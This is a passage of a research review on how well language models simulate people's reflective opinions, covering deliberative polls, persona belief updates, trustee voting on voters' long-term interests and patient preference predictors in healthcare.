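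The researchers treat this as another overshoot, but it works better as a control. Subtracting it leaves the part of each shift that depends on what the briefing was about:

| Model | After policy briefing | After irrelevant article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −0.75 | −0.61 |

The correction more than doubles GPT-5.1's error but removes over half of Gemini's shift. Gemini's remaining shift is about three times the published human figure and almost equal to the human figure of −0.62 with the fourth item reversed. The second comparison is rough, because the published control result can't be rescored in the same way. Nobody ran the control on the other three models. If Claude and DeepSeek drifted by the same 0.75 points, Claude's remaining shift would be −0.29, close to the published human figure, and DeepSeek's would be +0.77,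 even though it appears not to have moved.

The vague wording may explain some of the drift. Human participants understood from the context who "those people" were, but the model had to infer it, and a long article placed before the question could change that inference. Most of Gemini's apparent excess disappeared when the researchers named the opposing party. Its shift in that test, which left out independents, was only −0.34, compared with about −1.5 among Democrats and Republicans with the original wording. GPT-5.1's shift fell from about +0.39 to +0.24.

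### Does a stereotype explain the errors?

Wali and Tayyab attribute the errors to what they call self-sycophancy, in which a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of working out how that person would respond to the information. Ordinary sycophancy, by contrast, is telling users what they want to hear. On their account, GPT-5.1 associates partisans with hostility, and a political briefing brings that association out.

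The best evidence comes from a test in which the same personas answered questions about their own party. After the policy briefing, GPT-5.1's personas became more critical of the other party (+0.24) and much less critical of their own (−1.09), as a partisan stereotype would predict. Gemini's became less critical of the other party (−0.34) and more critical of their own (+0.42). The researchers call Gemini's pattern ingroup favouritism, but four of the five items are criticisms, so a higher score about their own party would normally mean the opposite. The study also has no human answers about people's own parties, so it can't show which of these changes are errors.

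Other results fit the explanation poorly. Among GPT-5.1's personas, hostility rose most for independents, who have no opposing party (+0.69, compared with +0.37 for Democrats and +0.41 for Republicans). On whether "those people" are thinking clearly, its Democrats and Republicans both became less hostile, as real Democrats and Republicans did, and only the independents raised the average. About two thirds of Gemini's shift remained when the party label was removed from its personas, although the remaining facts may still have suggested a party.

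About half of GPT-5.1's total rise came from one item, on whether the other side knows enough. Someone who has read a detailed briefing might well conclude that other people are ill-informed, whatever their party, and an article about pasta would not have that effect. This is a guess, but it would explain the largest shift without appealing to a stereotype of partisans. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that their evidence can't distinguish between a stereotype that overrides reasoning and associations the model learned in training.

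The models also had little opportunity to reason. The researchers turned off GPT-5.1's reasoning and limited each answer to a single number. Letting Gemini reason step by step corrected the direction of its errors but left its shift at more than five times the published human shift. Showing the models comments from simulated fellow participants reduced GPT-5.1's shift to +0.17 and increased Gemini's to about 18 times the human shift.

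### Briefings are only part of deliberation

The personas read a briefing, whereas the people also spent a weekend with supporters of the other party. That difference matters most for questions about what the other party is like. Stanford News quotes Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, saying that people "began to see one another as human beings". Reading a briefing may not have that effect.

Fishkin and colleagues give a reason for bringing people together: in earlier deliberative polls that separated the parts of the process, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. They also expect information alone to harden people's views on partisan subjects. If they are right, people who had read only the briefing might have barely shifted, like DeepSeek's personas, or even become more hostile, like GPT-5.1's. The hardening is doubtful, since a study by Wood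 and Porter that Wali and Tayyab cite found essentially no such backfire effect across 52 issues. America in One Room had no group that received only the briefing, so the correct shift for the models is unknown.

The comparison still shows that these models, used this way, don't reproduce the average effect of a deliberative weekend on how people see the other party. It provides less evidence about policy opinions, where three quarters of GPT-5.1's average shifts did not go in the opposite direction from people's.

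We can infer even less from it about individuals. The average human shift was −0.21, but there were large shifts in both directions, and a typical answer changed by 2.09 points between the two surveys. Some of that change must be the ordinary inconsistency seen when people answer the same question twice. Wali and Tayyab compared the direction of each persona's shift with that of the person it represented, leaving out cases where either did not move. On average, GPT-5.1's personas moved the opposite way 52.6% of the time, about what one would expect if their shifts were unrelated to the individuals. Better results would have been surprising, because the personas were based on 13 demographic facts and no record of the person's opinions.

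### A nuclear power poll in South Korea

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a different poll and newer models. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% initially wanted to resume construction. The share rose to 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and was 59.2% after a three-day session.

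The researchers built 498 simulated citizens using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents. Depending on which of six models played them, between 29% and 89% initially favoured resuming. After the agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments, support fell in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points. After three rounds of discussion, all six models produced a majority for abandoning the reactors, with 31% to 49% in favour of resuming. Here too, predicting no change in the real panel's opinion would have been far more accurate than the simulations, with an error of about two points.

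All six models correctly identified the panel's real recommendation when asked directly, without a persona, but did not use it when playing the citizens. This resembles the finding by Grief-Albert and colleagues that assistants estimate public opinion better than they act it out, although here the models only had to recall a past event to answer the direct question.

In another experiment, groups of six simulated Koreans discussed environmental and family policy. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and their discussions resembled real deliberation, with reasons on both sides and replies to one another. But with five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same final positions even when each agent saw only its own earlier statements. Asking the main model, GPT-6-sol, the same questions again without any discussion changed 16% of its answers.

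On six of seven questions, groups finished with similar opinions whether they started unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly divided. They usually finished on the side that most personas had chosen when the researchers first surveyed them. No real Koreans deliberated on these questions, so the final opinions could match what they would have concluded. But if opposite starting opinions lead to the same conclusion, the conclusion comes mostly from the model. A person given such a forecast of what they would conclude on reflection would learn little about themselves.

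In a related experiment with the simulated nuclear panel, Jang and colleagues showed each agent the same argument against its position and varied who had supposedly made it. Agents switched sides 81% to 93% of the time when the prompt attributed the argument to their own previous turn. They switched less often when the prompt attributed it to another participant than when it gave no source.

### Predicting one person's change of mind

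Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared individuals with language models' simulations of them. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on each topic and then answered again. Six models predicted each person's second answer from their first answer, the comments, and the person's demographics, personality scores and familiarity with the topic.

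When the prompt included the real first answer, five of the six models showed no significant bias in either direction, though their average errors still ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models also had to guess the first answer, all six made biased predictions. Removing the demographic facts and personality scores made no consistent difference.

Information about each person's initial opinion seems to have improved the models' predictions most. But the study's main comparisons don't test whether the models did better than a forecast that simply repeats each person's first answer. That forecast might be hard to beat, because people kept their original opinion more often than the models predicted.

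The models also wrongly predicted frequent small shifts in opinion, whereas people usually kept their views and occasionally changed them a lot. The models also failed to predict which comments each person would find convincing. Each person had ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and the average correlation between the models' rankings and people's was between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed with one another about the comments, but each model tended to rank the same ones highest no matter whom it was simulating. This may be the most serious failure for forecasting what someone would conclude on reflection, because the forecast depends on which reasons that person would find convincing.

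Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this using the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion, invite others to change it, and publicly mark any reply that does. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the user's view and one that had not. Eight models, each playing the person who wrote the post, judged the replies one at a time. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

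Some models accepted too many arguments and others too few, yet they agreed with one another considerably more than with the real posters. People were more likely to be persuaded by replies that used different vocabulary from the original post, which suggests new ideas, while the models favoured replies with similar vocabulary. The scores may understate the models' ability a little, since a poster might not have read every reply counted as unpersuasive. But only a great many unread replies could explain results this close to chance.

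Models simulating people can also be persuaded by repetition alone. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to persuade simulated people over four turns, and compared it with a "naive" persuader that just repeated that the proposition was true, or that it was false. The ordinary simulated people moved more in response to the repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one debate about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the simulated person's belief by less than one point out of 100, while repetition moved it by 89.

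Moore and colleagues then built a simulation that keeps a probability for each of several related beliefs and updates them after every message. This version resisted repetition, and an AI judge rated its behaviour 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for the ordinary simulation. But when the researchers compared its predictions with the beliefs of 76 real people, its average error was 0.143, almost the same as the ordinary simulation's 0.145. That test covered only one proposition, but it suggests that a simulation can update its beliefs in a convincingly human way without predicting what a particular person will conclude.

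### Real people in conversation with chatbots

Researchers can use a model to inform real people instead of asking it to imagine informed ones. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models. Most discussed a set of policy proposals, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers then compared the changes in opinion with those in four earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room, which had covered the same 65 proposals.

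Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chats, which lasted about ten minutes on average. The control group showed no such pattern. The association was only a tendency, but conversations like these could help supply the missing average for a reflective question at far lower cost than a weekend of deliberation in Dallas.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but it was essentially unchanged (+0.03) after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have agreed with users more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

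This method records people's actual reactions, so the model doesn't have to predict them. The model still chooses which facts and arguments people hear, so its own leanings could affect the result. The six models had very similar effects on people's opinions. That could mean they offered equally sound information or that they shared the same bias, and comparing the models can't show which.

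## Votes cast in a person's long-term interest

A forecast can also depart from a person's present opinion when it is based on what would be good for them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked language models how a voter would vote on a policy, and then how the policy would affect that voter's well-being over time. When the researchers chose votes based on long-term well-being, the votes moved toward the answers the models gave when no voter was specified.

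### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish delegates, who follow the preferences of the people they represent, from trustees, who follow their own judgement (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Representation*). Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in a 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol, arguing that a representative owes voters judgement as well as hard work.

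Pitkin (1967) explains in *The Concept of Representation* that Burke thought of interests as objective and impersonal. If so, a wise representative can identify them without asking anyone's opinion. But a reflective view belongs to a particular person, so a representative who has found the best policy still may not know what a given voter would conclude about it.

Most of the simulations described so far treat the model as a delegate, because researchers scored it against what people said. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models predict which of two policies a citizen prefers about 70% to 77% of the time. It calls letting digital twins decide for citizens a natural next step if the twins become accurate enough, but warns that citizens might then care less about understanding what they are voting for.

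### Thirty years of scores for an invented voter

Fulay and colleagues used 100 fictional American voters generated by GPT-4o: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. The model first produced demographic facts for each voter, then wrote a biography. Carlos Ramirez, for example, is a 29-year-old manager at a technology firm who votes Democratic, volunteers at church and plays in a local soccer league.

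GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku voted on behalf of these people. The votes covered 15 issues, each worded in two opposing ways. Ten were contested, such as immigration and the minimum wage. Experts largely agree on the other five, which were carbon emissions, genetically modified (GM) food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination.

For the delegate votes, the researchers simply asked each model how the person would vote. For the trustee votes, the model scored the person's well-being from 0 to 100 if the proposal passed and again if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. In the first of two methods, the model gave a score for each of the next six five-year periods, and the formula added them up:

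U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for the last five. The trustee votes yes if U is higher when the proposal passes. The researchers varied α between 0 and 1. At 1, all six periods count equally, and at 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before. Suppose a model gave these scores to Omar for a petrol tax that pays for better buses:

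| Years ahead | If the tax passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 40 | 55 |
| 5–10 | 45 | 55 |
| 10–15 | 55 | 55 |
| 15–20 | 60 | 55 |
| 20–25 | 65 | 55 |
| 25–30 | 70 | 55 |
| *Total with α = 1* | *335* | *330* |
| *Total with α = 0.5* | *90* | *108* |

The trustee would vote for the tax at α = 1 and against it at α = 0.5, even though the model's beliefs about Omar are the same in both cases.

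In the second method, the model gave only a short-term and a long-term score:

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

A high α now favours the short term, the opposite of the first method. The published averages combine the two methods, so the researchers presumably reversed one of the scales, although the paper does not describe that step.

One of the voters, Maria, is a Republican who looks after elderly parents. Claude scored universal healthcare for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term if it passed, and at 75 and 50 if it failed. The totals are equal when the short and long term have equal weight (α = 0.5), so Maria votes yes only if the long term counts for more.

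Finally, the researchers measured each model's default by asking whether it would support the proposal, with no voter in the prompt. This prompt was about the benefit to society, whereas the trustee prompts were about the benefit to one person.

### Votes moved toward the default

When the long term had the most weight, every model's trustee votes on the contested issues agreed with its default more often than its delegate votes did.

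| Model | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

GPT-4o predicted that 66% of the voters would support more immigration, but as a trustee it cast 98% of their votes in favour. It predicted 30% support for the opposite proposal, to limit or reduce immigration, and as a trustee cast 7% of the votes for it.

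On the settled issues, the trustee votes usually moved toward the expert position. Averaged over the four models, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as the main benefit of the trustee approach. But the models' defaults already matched the expert position in 39 of 40 cases, so a vote that moved toward the default nearly always moved toward the expert position. The study can't show whether the trustee prompts led the models to use evidence or just to repeat their defaults. A better test would use questions on which a model's default is wrong.

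Most of the movement on contested issues came from Republicans:

| Voters | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 73 points when the models predicted people's votes, but only 24 points when they judged which votes were in people's long-term interest.

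The starting gap may be exaggerated, however, because GPT-4o invented these Republicans, and the mega-study found that twins followed party ideology more closely than real people do. Nobody knows whether the delegate votes were accurate, because there were no real voters to compare them with.

### Results that depend on the wording

Some results appear to contradict the overall pattern, including Claude Sonnet's votes on the minimum wage. Sonnet had no consistent default on this issue. It opposed raising the minimum wage, but it also opposed keeping it at its current level or lowering it. Its trustee votes moved toward a higher minimum wage under both wordings. On the proposal to raise it, support went up from 64% to 72%, so agreement with Sonnet's default fell from 0.36 to 0.28.

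Whether hiring and admissions may consider race and gender is a clearer exception. By default, the two Claude models opposed this and the two GPT models supported it. Yet the trustee votes moved toward support in all four models, rising from 43% to 74% in Haiku. Haiku's voters also became less favourable to the opposite proposal, so the shift wasn't just a tendency to agree with any proposal. Fulay and colleagues note that the models' defaults on contested issues lean liberal. The trustee votes may reflect that general leaning more than a model's answer to any single question.

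GPT-4o mini, however, does seem to have favoured whatever was proposed. Its trustee votes were 100% in favour of allowing GM food and 97% in favour of banning it. They were also 100% in favour of keeping tariffs low and 97% in favour of raising them. The researchers suspect that this model was not capable enough to produce reliable scores.

A preference for "yes" could also explain part of GPT-4o's movement, because its default was usually yes to the first wording of an issue and no to the second. On the eight contested issues with this pattern, its votes moved toward the default by an average of 31 points under the first wording and 19 under the second. A preference for yes alone would have moved votes under the second wording away from the default, so it leaves most of the movement unexplained.

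The two larger models shifted more on contested issues than their smaller counterparts. GPT-4o, for example, shifted by 20 points and GPT-4o mini by about 10. The study tested only older models, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones.

### Bias or a correct estimate of someone's interests

Fulay and colleagues describe the movement on contested issues as bias, but a policy can be good for someone who would vote against it. Their example is Margaret Anne Thompson, a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. It scored her well-being with the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it.

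Margaret's vote changed because GPT-4o was now judging what would benefit her instead of what she would choose. The change did not come from the trustee caring more about the future, since the pension wins at every value of α. GPT-4o may well be right that she needs the money, although its reasoning does not mention the taxes that would pay for everyone's pension.

The results by income fit this explanation. Agreement with the default rose from 54% to 76% among voters earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000. Pensions, healthcare and housing probably help poorer people more, so the models could have estimated interests correctly on those issues.

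That is harder to believe about immigration. Its effects on individuals depend on their work, their housing and where they live, so a careful estimate ought to find some people who would lose from it. GPT-4o found almost none among 100 very different voters. It seems more likely that the model's view of what is good for society influenced its estimate for each person. The models also had to invent more because the time span was long. Twenty of the voters were 65 or older, and the first method still required scores for their well-being 25 to 30 years ahead.

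Even a perfect estimate of Margaret's interests would not establish what she would conclude on reflection. She might learn exactly how much a pension would help her and still vote no, because she thinks people should provide for themselves. A rich voter might likewise support a tax that would leave them worse off. Several of the trustee prompts defined well-being by things such as money, relationships and career, which leaves little room for convictions about fairness. The experiment is useful here mainly because it shows how much a model's own leanings can affect its answer once researchers stop asking what the person would do.

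### An argument for trusting the default

Someone could accept all of this and still think that the default is a good guide to what people would conclude on reflection. The argument would go like this:

- Reflection leads people toward what is true or reasonable.
- The model knows more about what is true or reasonable than the person does.
- So the model's default is a fair estimate of the person's reflective view.

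If this is right, a model that moves everyone toward its default is only predicting what they would conclude after careful thought. Two questions from the experiment help test this claim. The question of whether GM food is safe to eat is mostly about facts, while the question of whether pensions should be universal or individually earned is largely about values.

#### Does reflection lead toward the truth?

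For the safety of GM food, the first premise is almost true by definition, because a reflective view takes the relevant facts into account. If the evidence shows that GM food is safe, a person who has properly absorbed that evidence will no longer think the food is poisonous. They could still want to ban it for other reasons, such as disliking the companies that sell the seeds, so the premise supports a prediction about their belief more strongly than one about their vote.

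Applying the premise to pensions requires some reason to think that careful people end up agreeing about values. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines a historical argument from Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem*. Smith argues that moral argument helped people resolve deep disagreements about matters such as slavery and women's rights, so today's disagreements may end the same way. The philosopher Michael Huemer similarly argues that people abolished slavery because they came to see that it was unjust.

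Hassan grants that moral views have converged but doubts that reasoning was the cause. People also give way because a speaker is skilled or attractive, or because they fear standing out. In a 1936 experiment by M. A. Sherif, people watched a spot of light in a dark room and differed widely about how it seemed to move. When they had to describe the movement in front of a group, their answers became more alike. Some groups also lacked the resources or standing to object when a majority imposed its moral views.

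Hassan disputes the claim that moral agreement is evidence of moral truth. A forecaster needs to know only what people would conclude, and agreement would make that predictable even without any underlying truth. But agreement that comes from fear or charm is not the result of careful thought, so past agreement is only weak evidence that reflection would bring people to the same view of pensions.

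#### Does the model know more?

A model has read far more about GM food than almost any voter, so the second premise is strong on that question. The premise is weaker on the facts that make a policy good or bad for one person. Margaret would know how much she has saved and whether her daughter expects to find work, while the model has only a short biography.

The model at least knows more arguments about values. *Can AI do philosophy?*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives several reasons to expect AI to become good at philosophy. For example, progress in philosophy needs no physical experiments, and AI systems could presumably imitate whatever allows humans to do philosophy.

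In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also expects sufficiently advanced AI to be *able* to reason about values in ways that people would endorse. He is more worried about whether it will be *disposed* to. In training, developers can test a model's predictions against events, but nobody can run an experiment to check a conclusion in ethics. A model might therefore know how people would extend their values to a new case and still extend them differently.

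To predict what Margaret would think of universal pensions on reflection, a model also has to predict which arguments would persuade her. That is more useful than knowing the best arguments for and against them, but models did very badly at that kind of prediction in the test with Reddit comments.

#### Does the default express what the model knows?

The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that a model's default answer expresses its best judgement. Three of the four models rejected a ban on GM food and supported allowing it. Claude Sonnet rejected both the ban and the proposal to allow GM food, which described it as safe. Perhaps it objected to something in the wording, but a forecaster who took the second answer at face value would arrive at the opposite of the expert position. Asking several versions of a question would catch errors like this, so the default answer can still be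 a good starting point on factual matters.

On questions of value, the conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Suppose two reasonable views about pensions remain after careful reflection, with 60% of people favouring universal pensions and 40% favouring earned ones. A model could understand both positions perfectly and favour universal pensions by default. If it used that default as its forecast for everyone, it would be wrong about 40% of people, and it could not identify them from its knowledge of the arguments.

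### Choosing how someone reflects

The example assumes that each person has one reflective view. Carlsmith's essay gives reasons to doubt that as well. People's existing values and habits of reasoning cover familiar cases fairly well, but someone has to decide how to extend them to unfamiliar ones. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Even a single set of values could lead to different verdicts on this, depending on how someone refines and extends its concepts, and there may be no objectively correct method for doing so.

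Margaret's view of pensions could develop in several ways. She might spend a year visiting pensioners with nothing to live on. She might start from her belief in self-reliance, work out what it implies for people too ill to work, and remove any contradictions. Or she might debate the question with people who disagree with her. Each is a recognisable form of careful thought and need not involve false beliefs, but the first might lead her to support the pension and the second to oppose it.

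Going through all of these processes may not solve the problem, because the order could matter. If Margaret meets the pensioners first, she might treat self-reliance as a principle with many exceptions. If she works out her principles first, she might see the same pensioners as a reason to give to charity. She also can't settle the matter by picking whichever process she would approve of afterwards, since each one could lead her to approve of it.

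Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) lists choices that any process of reflection involves, such as how to resolve conflicts between a person's preferences, how much weight to give first intuitions compared with simple principles, and how far the person is willing to move from their present views. If a person's own attitudes settle these choices, people with different attitudes will reflect differently and may reach different conclusions.

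A prompt that asks what Margaret would conclude on reflection specifies none of this, so the model has to make these choices itself, usually without stating them. If it writes mostly about hardship, it is in effect following the first process, and if it looks for contradictions in her principles, the second. The model's prior therefore affects both the views it attributes to Margaret at the start and what it treats as reflection.

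Fulay and colleagues made one such choice visible by setting α themselves. In Maria's case, anyone can calculate that her vote changes when α is 0.5. If the researchers had only asked Claude which vote was in her long-term interest, Claude would have had to weigh the near and distant future without reporting the weights. Even in the published design, the model produces the scores that go into the formula.

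The person affected would struggle to notice this influence. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) studied people who helped personalise agents that would represent them on home energy use, a topic on which many had no settled views. The process made the agents appear to serve their users' interests, although training data and developers' decisions also guided the agents in important ways. Individual users could not easily see this without comparing many agents. Margaret would likewise read a sensible explanation of why a pension would help her, without learning that GPT-4o had cast all the other voters' ballots the same way.

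Some people object to this kind of influence in general. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Many wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias but disagreed about its direction. If Margaret were shown the forecasts from several kinds of reflection, she could at least choose among them herself.

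### Where convergence is plausible

A defender of the default can reply that people would diverge less than this suggests. *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that much apparent moral disagreement rests on disputed facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Others disagree because one of them has made a reasoning mistake that they would admit if someone pointed it out. Better information and advice could resolve both kinds of disagreement. People with very different outlooks also agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, which are useful for almost any purpose.

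Forethought nevertheless doubts that this agreement would survive long reflection. Two people who start in the same place and walk in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. People may agree now partly because they have reflected so little and feel social pressure to conform.

This objection is weaker for a vote on pensions than for Forethought's question of whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future. Such a future could require agreement even about which experiences are most valuable. A vote on pensions requires much less, since two people with different theories of well-being might both vote yes. Convergence is therefore more plausible for a practical choice between two options than for a complete set of values.

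The defence needs two kinds of convergence. First, the different ways Margaret might reflect must lead her to roughly the same view, or she has no single reflective view to predict. Second, different people must reach similar views, or one default cannot serve as an estimate for all of them. If Margaret would reject universal pensions after every kind of reflection and Carlos would support them after every kind, each would have a definite reflective view, but the default would be wrong about one of them.

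Both kinds of convergence are likely on whether GM food is safe, because the same evidence constrains everyone. They are also likely when people share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, as with Railton's dehydrated traveller. Some of the disagreement over universal pensions is about costs and effects, and reflection might resolve that part. The rest is about how to weigh security against self-reliance, and more facts may not lead people to agree on that.

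A researcher could have a model simulate many kinds of reflection for Margaret and check whether they lead to the same conclusion. If they don't, that would be a sign that the answer depends on the process. Agreement would be harder to interpret because the same model would have written every version, and its own leaning could produce the agreement, as it probably did among the simulated South Koreans.

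## Predicting treatment choices for patients who cannot decide

Hospitals often need to know what a particular patient would choose in a situation the patient may never have considered. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on tube feeding. She had not recorded her treatment wishes in an advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

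In many places, the person who decides for S, called a surrogate, is supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing as S would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. The counterfactual question resembles a question about S's reflective view, but it requires less extrapolation than Railton's A+ because answering it means imagining S able to decide, but not perfectly informed.

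In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) want to extrapolate a little further, so that a prediction fits the patient's deeper values even if the patient would have chosen otherwise. Their example is someone who would refuse drugs given through a drip only because of a morbid fear of needles. Such predictions are harder to test because, although patients can report what they would choose, someone else has to decide which of their attitudes are values and which are only fears.

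### How accurately families predict

To measure surrogates' accuracy, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to someone who can still decide, ask which treatments they would want, and separately ask their surrogate to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that across 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were correct about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the legal next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

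Earp and colleagues call this only slightly better than chance. That is a little harsh, since a coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but a tougher baseline supports them. Shalowitz and colleagues wrote a simple rule that ignores who the patient is. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and not otherwise. In the scenarios where the researchers could score both, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many scenarios gave no numerical chance of recovery, so the researchers had the rule predict "yes" for hopeful descriptions and "no" for gloomy ones, which gave it some help.

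The rule works like an item-mean surrogate, yet relatives who had known the patient for years were no more accurate on average. They may still have known things the rule missed, if they were right about some unusual patients and wrong about some typical ones. Total scores can't show this, so surrogates need to be tested for person-specific signal in the same way as digital twins.

### From group averages to personal records

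In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and about their age, gender, religion, education, attitudes and experiences. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's preferences from the answers of similar people. For S, the model might show that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue.

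Critics objected that this would decide S's treatment by what other people want. Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalized version. They would fine-tune a language model on material such as the patient's emails, health records, questionnaire answers and choices in specially designed experiments. If the patient had already lost capacity, relatives could also answer questions. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how much they would want their family involved, and how certain they would be.

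One argument for using personal data is that it could make predictions more accurate. A prediction based on groups will be wrong about people who differ from their group, whereas S's own writing might show that she would want feeding to continue. Earp and colleagues also think a prediction based on S's own values does more to respect her former autonomy, an argument that would apply even if the two methods were equally accurate. Some critics reply that a machine cannot appreciate her reasons, but people would accept a relative's report of what S had recently said she wanted even if the relative did not understand why.

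That is a good answer when the record contains something like that conversation. When it doesn't, the argument from respect depends on how much of the prediction comes from S. The early evidence for accuracy was also indirect. It included predictions of film ratings and Kim and Lee's predictions of survey answers. Kim and Lee's predictions were much less accurate on questions nobody had answered.

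### Missing evidence and changing values

Health records may contain little about what a patient would choose. To find material for an experiment on how clinical models respond to patients' wishes, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) searched 98,759 notes by community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators. An automated filter flagged only 69 as involving decisions that depend on a patient's preferences. The filter may have missed some, and hospital notes might contain more, but most of the notes searched were evidently about other things.

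Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, worry that even a fine-tuned model could default to the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control how strongly fine-tuning changes a model, and that only testing will show whether the original data or the fine-tuning data has more influence. Adjusting the fine-tuning may help when a patient's writing contradicts the model's default. But more training on S's emails can't reveal her opinion of tube feeding if she never expressed one.

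Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the record shows what the patient wanted, the family can read it and doesn't need a prediction. If the record doesn't show this, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people, as the demographic predictor would, but its prediction looks personal. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would show relatives the patient's own statements, with dates and sources, instead of generating an answer.

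The dilemma leaves out records that are relevant but indirect, which may be the most common kind. For example, Marchegiani's own illustration of the search tool lists "My faith is a big part of who I am" among the statements in favour of continuing treatment, and registration as an organ donor among those against. Neither is about life support, so sorting them this way requires assumptions about believers and donors. Leaving the statements unsorted would avoid this, but the relatives would then have to interpret them, and relatives are often wrong too.

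A record can also be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable as their health changed, but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably. A model could interpret a patient's old letters correctly and still be wrong about what that patient would want after months of illness.

Finally, a model can write a persuasive explanation for a guess. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that how confident a model sounds does not show how certain its answer is. They also suggest that a model could support its prediction by citing, for example, an email in which the patient said they would never want to live unable to communicate. The citation would be useful if the family could find the email. But Marchegiani points out that there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular document,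 and the model might have invented the email.

### What researchers have tested

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), on which Starke and Jox also worked, describes the first predictor built with machine learning. The predictor, which was not a language model, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and was right up to 70.6% of the time. That is close to the 68% for surrogates, but the two figures come from different people and questions. How much the Swiss participants agreed also matters, because if 70% of them had given the same answer, predicting that answer for everyone would have been about as accurate.

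*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients that researchers generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on health, and cost. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues report that earlier work with such models was about 70% accurate in predicting average choices among patients with similar preferences. They say it is unclear whether models can predict the choices of individuals whose preferences differ.

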